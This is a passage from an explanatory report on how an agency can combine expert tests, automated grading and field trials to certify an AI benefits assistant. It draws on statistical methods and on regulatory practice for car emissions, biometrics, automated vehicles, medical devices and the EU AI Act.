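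Even a simple count depended on how NIST processed the annotations. Annotators decided whether an application had violated a guardrail, by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content:

| Annotators' decision | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

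Calibration usually means getting graders to interpret a question in the same way. Among the definite decisions, the violation rate fell from 29% to 18%. But if every undecided case counts as no violation, the first rate is 19% and the fall almost disappears. The second set is less than a third the size of the first, so the rates may differ partly because the sets cover different dialogues.

NIST acknowledges the pilot's limits. Model testing used only 16 scripted prompts across the three tasks, and user ratings came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The totals have no margins of error, because NIST has not yet worked out how to carry uncertainty through the tree to the total. NIST warns against comparing the three applications, since each did a different task. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the evaluation plan says ARIA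 is not a certification programme. The agency can still copy the tree, because it lets a reader trace a total of 6.30 back to eight prompts about a barbecue.

### Three decision rules

The strictest common rule is that the assistant must pass every method. Suppose the agency uses an expert test and a field test, and each would wrongly accept a faulty assistant 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both accept it only 4% of the time ($0.2^2$). If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance is

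$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance that one test accepts it. With $\rho = 0.5$, this gives $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 12\%$, three times as high.

Requiring a product to pass both tests also makes rejecting a good one more likely. If each test wrongly fails a sound assistant 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the assistant will fail at least one of the two tests 19% of the time ($1 - 0.9^2$). With five such tests, that rises to 41%. An agency that keeps adding tests for safety may end up buying nothing, or may start waiving failures, which is worse because nobody has planned how to do it.

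A weighted total has the opposite weakness, because a good score can make up for a bad one. Say the agency gives the benchmark a weight of 40%, and the expert review and the field test 30% each. An assistant that scores 99%, 97% and 91% gets a total of 96% and passes, although claimants get acceptable answers only 91% of the time. The red-team report can't be included in the total, because it has no failure rate.

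The stated weights can also be misleading when the agency compares products. If bidders' benchmark scores are between 97% and 99% while their field scores range from 85% to 96%, the field test will largely decide the ranking, even though it has the lower weight. A weighted total is more useful for choosing among bidders that have already met every requirement, when a little more clarity might reasonably make up for a slightly higher price.

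Under the third rule, expert tests are a gate and field data are the final evidence. The gate rejects products that are clearly bad or that fail in a way the agency has declared unacceptable. The field test then decides whether the assistant meets the 95% requirement, and a high benchmark score can't make up for a failed field test. A product must still pass both tests, but the gate can be lenient because the field test determines the final decision.

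Suppose the gate accepts half of all faulty assistants but rejects only 1% of sound ones:

| Rule | Faulty assistants accepted | Sound assistants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% |
| Both tests must pass, unrelated errors | 4% | 19% |
| Both tests must pass, correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Lenient gate, then field test, unrelated errors | 10% | 11% |

The gate halves the number of faulty assistants that the agency accepts, while rejecting very few additional sound ones. It also stops half of the faulty assistants before the field test, so they never deal with claimants. If a false-pass rate of 10% is still too high, the agency can run a larger field test, which reduces both false passes and false rejections.

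The third rule suits the agency best, because the agency's claim is about answers to the public and only the field test measures those directly. But a good field result shouldn't override the gate on serious failures. If a red team gets the assistant to tell someone not to report a new job, 500 ordinary conversations without that mistake don't cancel the finding, because they are too few to rule out a mistake that happens once in a thousand conversations.

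### Why two tests are rarely independent

How much a second test helps depends heavily on the correlation between its errors and those of the first, which an agency with one product can't measure. But the agency can look for flaws that would make both tests wrong. For example, if caseworkers grade the expert test and the field test from the same outdated list of benefit rates, they will mark the same wrong amounts as correct in both.

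Automated graders are especially likely to share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine of them label 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39, so the design-effect formula for repeated conversations with the same user gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

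independent graders' worth of information. Using a different type of program may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of automated grader, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model.

Safety engineers have studied this problem for decades, because they often support a claim about critical software with two separate arguments, or "legs". For example, the safety case for the software that helps to shut down the reactor in an emergency at the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power plant had two legs. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) work out how much confidence a second leg adds. As in the strictest rule above, the claim is rejected if the evidence from either leg goes against it.

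Suppose a successful test leaves 10% doubt about a claim even if all of the test's assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. To be cautious, Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the claim as false if the assumptions are false. The total doubt is then $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 19\%$, so confidence is 81%. More testing of the same kind could reduce only the first 10%, so confidence would never exceed 90%, even with endless data.

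A second leg helps when its assumptions can be true while those of the first are false. If $r$ is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false, the doubt becomes $0.1(1-r) + r$:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is implausible. When engineers discover that one assumption was wrong, they learn that they understood the system less well than they thought, which is a reason to doubt their other assumptions. Physicists were similarly overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, even though many separate teams were checking one another.

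The agency can deliberately choose tests with different weaknesses. If caseworkers graded the expert test, the agency could check part of the field test against payment records, which don't depend on what caseworkers know. It could also have someone who didn't write the test questions choose which live conversations to grade.

Adding a second line of evidence can reduce confidence in a safety claim, as Littlewood and Wright (2007) found in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They modelled software that passes a long series of tests and has a mathematical proof that it matches its specification. In one example, the tests alone and the proof alone each left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. In another, 10,006 tests without a failure gave 99.96% confidence, but adding a successful proof lowered it to 96.7%.

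The reason is that, in their model, a wrong specification never prevents a successful proof, so a success can be a sign that the specification is wrong. If it is, the procedure that marked the tests is probably wrong too, and the 10,006 clean results are weaker evidence. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold beliefs quite like these, but the reasoning is familiar from everyday life. If the automated grader gives the assistant a perfect score in both the expert test and the field test, the agency should check that the grader can reject anything.

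Both studies focus on the risk of accepting false claims. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that rejecting true claims also matters, but they don't address it. The agency can't ignore it, because wrongly failing a system also does harm.

### Combining automated grades with expert grades

If the field test decides the purchase, its result should be as precise as the agency can afford. An automated grader can mark every live answer, while caseworkers can only grade a sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by using the sample to measure the grader's bias, then subtracting that bias from the grader's result for all the answers.

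Let $\bar f_N$ be the share of all $N$ live answers that the automated grader accepts. In a random sample of $n$ answers, let $\bar f_n$ be the share that the grader accepts and $\bar Y_n$ the share that the caseworkers accept. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N - (\bar f_n - \bar Y_n)$$

and its 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

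where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the difference between the grader's mark and the caseworker's, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the grader's marks.

Say the automated grader accepts 96% of 20,000 live answers. In a random sample of 500, caseworkers accept 3 percentage points fewer than the grader and disagree with it on 5%, or 25 answers. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The estimate is $96\% - 3\% = 93\%$.
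2. A disagreement counts as 1 or −1 and an agreement as 0, so the variance of the difference is $0.05 - 0.03^2 = 0.0491$. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0000982.
3. The variance of the grader's marks is $0.96 \times 0.04 = 0.0384$. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.0000019, which hardly matters.
4. The standard error is the square root of the sum, or 1.0 point, and the interval runs from about 91.0% to 95.0%.

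Before rounding, the upper limit is 94.96%. The whole interval is just below 95%, so the assistant misses its requirement. (The formula leaves out differences in strictness between caseworkers, which would widen the interval to include 95%. That wouldn't save the assistant, because the agency needs evidence that it meets the requirement, and the lower limit is 4 points short.)

The 20,000 automated grades save only about 150 expert grades, or five hours' work at two minutes each. If the automated grader accepted 96% of the sample too, the caseworkers accepted 465 of the 500 answers. Those 500 expert grades alone give an interval from 90.8% to 95.2%. Caseworkers would have to grade about 650 answers to match the narrower interval without the automated grader.

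The saving is small because the grader misses most of the bad answers. The figures imply that it accepted 20 of the 35 answers that caseworkers rejected, and rejected five that they accepted. A grader that accepted every answer would provide no information, yet it would disagree with the caseworkers on only 7% of answers. If the gap stayed at 3 points, disagreement above about 6.5% would make the combined interval wider than the interval from the caseworkers alone.

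*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the automated grades a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the grader is biased. Here the best weight is about 0.7, which narrows the interval slightly, to 91.1%–94.9%.

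The caseworkers have to grade a random sample, because their corrections must also apply to the answers they didn't grade. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) also warns against "double-dipping", or using the same data to build the grader and to correct it. In the paper's test on house prices, this made the intervals too narrow. The agency would make the same mistake if it rewrote the grader's instructions to fit the 500 expert grades and then used those grades to measure the grader's bias.

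The agency could instead use the correction for a lenient grader's error rates, which also gives 93% here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this approach and gives confidence intervals for it. With this approach, the agency could measure the error rates once and reuse them for other products, as long as the rates stay the same.

Automated graders are often more accurate on some models than on others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that they overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a grader will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested applying the same correction for grader error to two models. On biology questions, a grader could tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well for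 one model but barely for the other. In one biology comparison, the shared correction led to high confidence that the worse model was the better one.

A borrowed correction could also change the agency's verdict. In the field test, the grader caught 15 of 35 bad answers, or 43%. If it had caught 70% of the bad answers from the vendor's previous assistant, and the agency used that rate, the corrected figure would be

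$$\frac{0.96 - 0.30}{0.989 - 0.30} \approx 95.8\%$$

and the assistant would appear to meet its requirement. (The 0.989 is the share of good answers that the grader accepts.) The agency therefore needs a new expert sample for every product, and probably for every major release.

### Updating an earlier belief

The analysis so far has used only the field test, but the agency knew something about the assistant before the test began. Bayesian updating includes that knowledge. It multiplies the pre-test odds that the assistant is sound by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a sound assistant produces the observed result as a faulty one does.

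Suppose 70% of the assistants that vendors submit are sound, so the starting odds that an assistant is sound are 7 to 3. At the earlier error rates, sound assistants pass a test 90% of the time and faulty ones 20%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5. The odds become 10.5 to 1, a 91% chance that the assistant is sound. If the second test's errors are unrelated to the first's, a second pass multiplies the odds by another 4.5 and raises the chance to 98%.

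With a correlation of 0.5 between the tests, sound assistants pass both 85.5% of the time and faulty ones 12%. Passing both then multiplies the odds that an assistant is sound by about 7, which puts the probability at 94%. If the agency treated the tests as independent, it would multiply the odds by 20 and put the chance that the assistant is faulty at 2% instead of almost 6%. With the same correlation, if only 30% of submitted assistants were sound, one that passed both tests would have just a 75% chance of being sound.

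The same approach works for the share of acceptable answers. The agency can express its starting view as a number of imaginary answers that it has already seen, then add the real ones. In the field test, caseworkers accepted 465 of 500 answers. Leaving out the automated grades for simplicity, the chance that the true share is at least 95% depends on the starting view:

| Starting view | Chance before the field test | Chance after it |
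|---|---|---|
| Every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 5% | 2% |
| The vendor's 400 test answers count a tenth as much as live ones | 50% | 3% |
| The vendor's 400 test answers count fully | 90% | 24% |
| An enthusiast's belief, worth 2,000 answers at 97% | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

The first two views lead to the same decision. Counting the vendor's answers fully makes the case look less settled, but assumes that test questions and claimants' questions are equally hard. The enthusiast's belief completely outweighs the field test, so the test has no effect on the decision.

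*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that expert judgement is unavoidable, because much of the uncertainty about software comes from what people don't know about it. That seems right. An agency that ignores all its earlier evidence, or gives the benchmark a weight of 40%, is also making a judgement, but less openly. Some people avoid Bayesian methods because choosing a starting view takes judgement. Their objection is reasonable when a vendor chooses that view, or when anyone chooses it after seeing the results.

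Data from earlier products make a better starting point than enthusiasm. For example, the regulator's data on five assistants predict about 93% in use, which gives roughly a 9% chance of meeting the requirement before the field result is included and about 1% after. The agency should write down its starting estimate before the test and publish the field result separately, so that anyone who disagrees with the estimate can redo the calculation with their own.

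## How regulators already combine test methods

Regulators of cars, face recognition and medical devices have combined laboratory and field evidence for years. Their schemes differ most in who does the testing and what happens when results conflict.

| Scheme | Before approval | In the field | Who tests | How the results are joined | If they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions (EU) | Laboratory test and road drive | Checks on cars already sold | Approval authorities and their laboratories | The model must pass both | No approval, or a recall |
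| Biometrics (ISO/IEC 19795) | Stored images, then volunteers in a mock-up | Real site, real users | Whoever commissions the test | Each stage narrows the choice | No fixed rule |
| Automated vehicles (UN, EU) | Audit, simulation, track and road tests | Monitoring and reports | Manufacturer, with checks by the authority | One written safety case | More tests, correction or loss of approval |
| Medical devices (US) | Manufacturer's studies | Reports of harm, sometimes further studies | Manufacturer, with official review | Case-by-case judgement | Correction or recall |
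| High-risk AI (EU) | Self-check or outside assessment | Optional trial before sale, monitoring after it | Vendor, or an outside body for some biometrics | Technical file | Vendor must correct or withdraw the product |

### Car emissions before and after the road test

Until 2017, a new car model sold in the EU had to pass its pollution test on rollers in a laboratory. The test lasted 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and followed the same speeds every time. This made it very repeatable, but also easy to design a car around. Volkswagen used software that recognised the test. Other manufacturers could gain a lot just by tuning the exhaust treatment for the laboratory's mild temperatures and letting it do less in the cold.

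The limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre. In 2017, Germany's environment agency estimated that diesel cars that had passed the laboratory test for that limit emitted an average of 507 milligrams per kilometre in real driving, more than six times the limit.

From September 2017, new models also had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. Regulators let the road result exceed the limit by a set factor, which they lowered over time:

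| New models from | Permitted factor | Highest road result (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The German agency later estimated emissions from diesel cars approved with the road test at roughly 50 milligrams, about 90% less than before. The road test probably wasn't the only cause of the drop, since exhaust technology was improving anyway and the Volkswagen scandal put manufacturers under pressure.

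The permitted factor included a small margin because portable instruments are less exact than laboratory ones, and its original value of 2.1 also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged that value in court and won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

A new car model that measured 110 milligrams on the road in 2020 passed because regulators gave the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt. The benefits agency applies its margin against the vendor, refusing an assistant unless the evidence puts it above 95%. Either choice can be reasonable, but a certificate should state which one the certifier made.

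Regulators never introduced a binding road test of this kind for fuel consumption. Cars from 2001 used less than 10% more fuel on the road than their official figures, but by 2015 the gap was around 40%. The EU then introduced a more realistic laboratory test and made fuel meters compulsory in new cars. The European Commission published the first meter results in 2024, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24% more than the official figure and diesels 18% more, but plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times as much. The hybrids' gap was so large mainly because owners charged them far less often than the official calculation assumed. A benefits test can go wrong in the same way if it assumes that most claimants ask clear questions.

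### Three stages of biometric testing

Biometric systems recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features. ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing them, describes three kinds of test. In a technology test, software compares stored images, so every product gets the same inputs and anyone with the images can repeat the test. In a scenario test, volunteers use the whole system, including the camera, in a mock-up of the intended setting. An operational test measures the system at a real site with its real users, though testers may not know who those users are and so can't always tell whether a match is correct.

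The stages give different error rates partly because they count different things. A technology test reports the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons in which the software fails to recognise two images of the same person. A traveller at a gate can also fail because the camera never gets a usable image. If every traveller has one attempt, the false rejection rate is

$$\text{FRR} = \text{FTA} + (1 - \text{FTA}) \times \text{FNMR}$$

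where FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate and FNMR the false non-match rate. With software that misses 0.3% of matches and a camera that fails for 5% of people, the gate rejects about 5.3% of the travellers it should accept. Software ten times as good would only lower that to 5.0%.

In 2020, two US agencies used different methods to test how well face recognition works on people wearing masks. NIST drew digital masks on stored photographs and tested 89 programs. The best ones failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and 5% with them, while many otherwise competent programs failed to match 20% to 50% of people with masks. A few months later, the Department of Homeland Security had 582 volunteers walk through a mock-up with and without their own masks. The best combination of camera and software identified almost everyone without a mask and 96% of people with one, which was similar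 to NIST's best results. But the median combination identified only 93% without masks and 77% with them. The tasks differed somewhat, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a buyer who had seen only the 0.3% failure rate could easily have expected too much from an ordinary installation.

Operational results can also be hard to interpret. Researchers from the University of Essex observed six trials in which London's police scanned crowds for wanted people. The system produced 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the remaining 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person. The researchers could therefore confirm only eight of the 42 matches, or 19%. The police preferred to divide the false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. The police figure measures how likely a passer-by is to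 trigger a false alert, while the researchers' figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert.

ISO/IEC 19795 sets out how to run and report these tests, but leaves the decision to the buyer. A sensible buyer would use technology tests to make a shortlist and a scenario test to choose from it, then test the chosen system on site. If it performs worse there, comparing image quality and matching errors at each stage can show whether the camera, the software or the users' behaviour is the cause.

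### Automated vehicles

A 20-minute drive cannot cover everything a driverless car may meet, so the UN's approach uses five kinds of evidence. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists them as simulation, tests on a closed track, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring once the cars are in service. Simulation covers many dangerous situations cheaply, track tests check some of them with a real car, and road tests add ordinary traffic. The audit covers how the manufacturer finds and corrects hazards.

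The manufacturer combines the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules set no numerical performance requirements. One requirement is only that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, meet strict credibility criteria. A written argument suits a task too varied for one score, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same safety case. They could check for such disagreement by independently judging the same few cases, as the benefits agency did with its caseworkers.

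The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026 (ERTICO, *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). UN Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A parallel global rule also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides how much of that rule to put into national law (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Officials issued a guidance document for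 both rules on 13 November, and GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, reports that a vote on it should follow in March.

### Checking the simulator and the test track

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. A simulator gives false confidence if it is more forgiving than real driving, and raises false alarms if it has unrealistic faults. Failures found in simulation may also only partly carry over to a physical vehicle. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one possible difference: the sensor data, how the system drives, how the vehicle moves, and whether anyone gets hurt. A simulator may therefore produce convincing camera images even though no one has checked whether its cars crash in the same situations as real ones.

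*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) explains that some earlier UN rules accept virtual tests only if the manufacturer has validated them against physical tests at the same facility. The original 2022 text of the EU's law on driverless vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to show how well the simulator's results match physical ones and in which situations. They must also estimate the simulator's uncertainty and add a safety margin where necessary. The authority can't approve a vehicle on simulation alone, however good the simulator is. It must also run or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as a pedestrian stepping into the lane at 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h.

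The authority also chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curve. The main weakness of the old emissions procedure was that manufacturers could build a vehicle for one known test, which is much harder when the authority chooses the conditions. The tests still cover only a small sample of conditions, so the manufacturer has to argue separately that the vehicle is safe in untested ones.

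For approved vehicles, the EU law requires a yearly report showing "no inconsistencies" with the safety performance assessed before sale. Manufacturers must report without delay any crash that injures someone, and must report some other problems within a month. The authority can withdraw the manufacturer's safety management certificate, which lasts at most three years, and the vehicle can then lose its approval. Manufacturers can therefore be penalized when field results conflict with test results. But the manufacturer writes the yearly report, and the law doesn't specify how large a difference counts as an inconsistency.

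The EU also limited how many people an undetected fault could affect. Its special scheme for driverless vehicles capped registrations at 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) moves towards lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. It adds tests for these cars, including some with a small obstacle placed behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. But the limit also makes field evidence accumulate slowly. If 1,500 cars each drove 50,000 kilometres in a year, we would expect only about half a death at the US rate used in the earlier driving-miles calculation, so a year without deaths would prove very little.

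Near misses provide more data. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs used records of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). Such a measure could give an early warning, but most alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. Automated cars may also crash in different ways from human drivers.

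Field evidence can also reveal a specific fault in a system with a good average safety record. From August 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's robotaxis illegally passing stopped buses about 20 times, including after a first software fix. Waymo recalled the software in December. Over the same period, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The bus cameras were useful partly because they belonged to neither Waymo nor its regulator.

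The UN scheme still has gaps. In a September 2026 paper, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 without matching assessments, and assessments without matching requirements. A certificate could therefore cover a requirement that nobody had been told how to check. Japan raised a different problem with cars in which a single AI model does all the driving. An assessor can see little of how such a model reaches a decision and may struggle to reproduce a failure. Examining the design is then less informative, so more of the evidence has to come from tests and use.

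### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices by judging whether they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The manufacturer runs the studies and the FDA reviews them. Many of these studies use stored scans or records, so they resemble benchmarks more than field tests.

IDx-DR, which detects eye damage from diabetes, was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking it, and it had to pass a test closer to real use. The company enrolled 900 patients at ten ordinary clinics, where staff with no experience of eye photography learned to use the camera. The study's preset targets were to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. The 95% interval for the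 detection rate ran from about 82% to 91%, so the study didn't show that the true rate was above 85%. IDx-DR would have needed more patients to meet the benefits agency's stricter rule.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and the FDA can require further studies. Of the 950 AI devices covered in a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article, 60 had been recalled, with 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without any clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. Use in clinics revealed problems that premarket review had missed. The number of recalls can't give a failure rate, because a recall happens only after someone notices a fault and reports it.

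The FDA has also been developing rules for AI that changes after approval. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes a future change, how it will test the changed device, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the change without a new application. For example, it might retrain the software on images from a new scanner, provided that accuracy on the old scanners doesn't fall. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA asked for results from different groups of patients and proposed that manufacturers monitor performance after sale. It updated its guidance on change control plans in August, and in September it asked the public how best to detect a decline in performance once a device is in use.

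The FDA's more recent steps rely less on review before sale. In December 2025 it announced a pilot, TEMPO, in which some manufacturers can supply digital devices for long-term conditions without the usual prior authorisation while they collect and report results from patients. In January 2026 it revised its guidance so that more software that advises doctors could avoid review. TEMPO could produce better field evidence than many ordinary clearances do, but patients will be using the devices before anyone knows the results. Software that avoids review may produce no evidence, either before sale or in the field, unless a hospital tests it.

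### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" uses of AI, including deciding who can receive public benefits. The benefits assistant is probably not high-risk if it only explains benefit rules, but it would be if caseworkers used it to assess a person's claim.

Even then, the vendor could use the Act's internal control procedure, in which it checks its own quality management, technical documentation and monitoring plan, then declares that the product complies. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration rather than a certification. Biometric systems are the main exception among the listed uses. Their vendors can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, has to examine the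 product. It can ask for more evidence or run tests itself, and its certificate lasts at most four years.

Two assessors are preparing for this work. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that DEKRA was the first company accredited for it, by the Dutch national accreditation council. BSI received a temporary accreditation from the same council on 24 March (BSI, 2026). Both accreditations cover systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. Accreditation shows that an assessor is competent, but a member state still has to designate it as a notified body. Emotion recognition will be much harder to test than identification, because no document records what someone felt in the way a passport records who they are.

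The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late. The draft standard on quality management had reached public consultation only that October. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometrics and benefits decisions, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

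Article 60 of the Act lets vendors test the listed high-risk systems in real conditions before sale. The vendor needs an approved plan and may test for up to six months, extendable once by another six. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time, and the vendor must be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. The agency's test from April to June would fit these conditions. But requiring consent brings back the problem of relying on volunteers. The agency could ask everyone the same short background questions and report how those who agree differ from those who refuse.

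A trial under Article 60 of the EU AI Act is optional, so a vendor can reach the market with only its own expert tests. Once the system is on the market, the vendor must monitor it and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The vendor must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which a buyer can compare with results in use. Unlike the emissions rules, the Act doesn't set a permitted gap between the two figures, but the buyer can put one in the contract.

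### What carries over to AI assistants

The agency can copy the way the EU authority tests driverless vehicles. It should choose the questions itself after the vendor has frozen the release, and vary their wording and details. It can also use simulated claimants, as vehicle regulators use simulated roads. Language models can play claimants in thousands of conversations at little cost, but the agency first needs to check whether the assistant fails in the same situations with real people. A match between simulated and real results on housing questions is only weak evidence of a match on disability questions.

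Evaluators could follow biometric testing in counting the cases where the system produces no output. Suppose the assistant times out on 3% of questions and gives acceptable answers to 96.5% of the rest. Then only $0.97 \times 0.965 = 93.6\%$ of the public's questions get an acceptable answer, which is below the requirement. A vendor that leaves out timeouts could truthfully report 96.5%.

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) describes how the US Air Force requires an aircraft to meet its technical specification first and then to perform under realistic conditions. An aircraft that fails the realistic test goes back to technical testing, however well it did there before. The agency could do the same, and add the failed conversations to the expert test so that the next release has to handle them.

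Other parts of these schemes depend on a product that changes slowly. The National Academies committee concludes that a strict division into two phases doesn't work for AI, because deployed models keep meeting new conditions and need regular retraining. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested that vehicle regulators should assess how a manufacturer manages its AI, to avoid re-approving every model update. That would save a lot of testing, but a well-run company can still release a bad update. An FDA-style change plan is safer because it names the test that each update must pass. It works less well if the vendor rents its model from another company, which may change the model without describing the change. The UK has raised similar concerns about approving a driving system separately from the car, including suppliers that withhold information and uncertainty about who is legally responsible.

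Open-ended use is harder to certify. A driverless car's approval lists the roads, speeds and weather it can handle, which testers can use to choose situations. But a person can ask a general-purpose assistant for a recipe, tax advice and help with chest pain in the same conversation. Nobody can list every such use, so a certifier can realistically cover only particular ones. The agency's task is easier because it can limit its assistant to three benefits and have it pass everything else to staff, though it then needs to test whether the assistant keeps to that limit.

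Assistants also lack an agreed unit of exposure. Vehicle regulators count events per kilometre or per hour, but an assistant's failures could be counted per message, conversation, user or completed task, and a product change can alter one rate without affecting another. Suppose the assistant sends 20,000 messages a month, one to each claimant, and 1,000 are unacceptable. A new release asks every claimant a clarifying question before answering, so it sends 40,000 messages, and 1,000 claimants still get a bad answer. The failure rate per message falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the rate per claimant stays at 5%. The agency should report failures per claimant as well, and use the same definition in the expert test, the field test and the monthly audit.

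## Writing the rules for certification and purchase

An agency that buys many AI products needs a rule, written before any vendor applies, for how much evidence each purchase requires. A field trial of software that suggests titles for meeting notes would waste money. But an agency that relied on the vendor's benchmark would have approved a benefits assistant that gives acceptable answers only 93% of the time in use.

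### Matching the evidence to the harm

The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a wrong output can do, whether anyone is likely to catch it in time, and whether the agency can undo the damage.

| What a failure can do | Example | Evidence before approval | Form of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste time, with staff reading every output before they use it | Summaries of internal meetings | One method: an expert test, or the vendor's own test if the agency regrades a sample | Full |
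| Cost people money that the agency can find and repay | The benefits assistant | Two methods: expert tests as a gate, then silent running | Provisional, for a limited share of users, until live results confirm the claim |
| Seriously or permanently harm a person | Advice on medication | The same two methods, with an outside laboratory running the expert tests | Provisional, with a qualified person checking every output, until live results arrive |
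| Do severe harm too rarely for any affordable test to show | Software that can change everyone's payment records | Both methods, plus a review of the design and of the vendor's processes | Only if limits on the software's access cap the harm |

One method is enough to refuse a product, whatever the stakes. If an assistant gets only 80% on a fair expert test, the agency has no reason to try it on claimants. One method can also support a claim about results on the test itself, such as which of four bidders did best on the same questions.

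Provisional approval limits the damage from a false pass. Suppose 92% of the assistant's answers are actually acceptable, when the requirement is 95%. If it serves a quarter of visitors for three months, it gives 15,000 answers, and about 450 more of them are unacceptable than the requirement allows. With a full release over the same period, the excess would be about 1,800. A provisional approval can become permanent because nobody wants to switch off a working service, so it should lapse on a fixed date unless the live results have arrived and are good enough.

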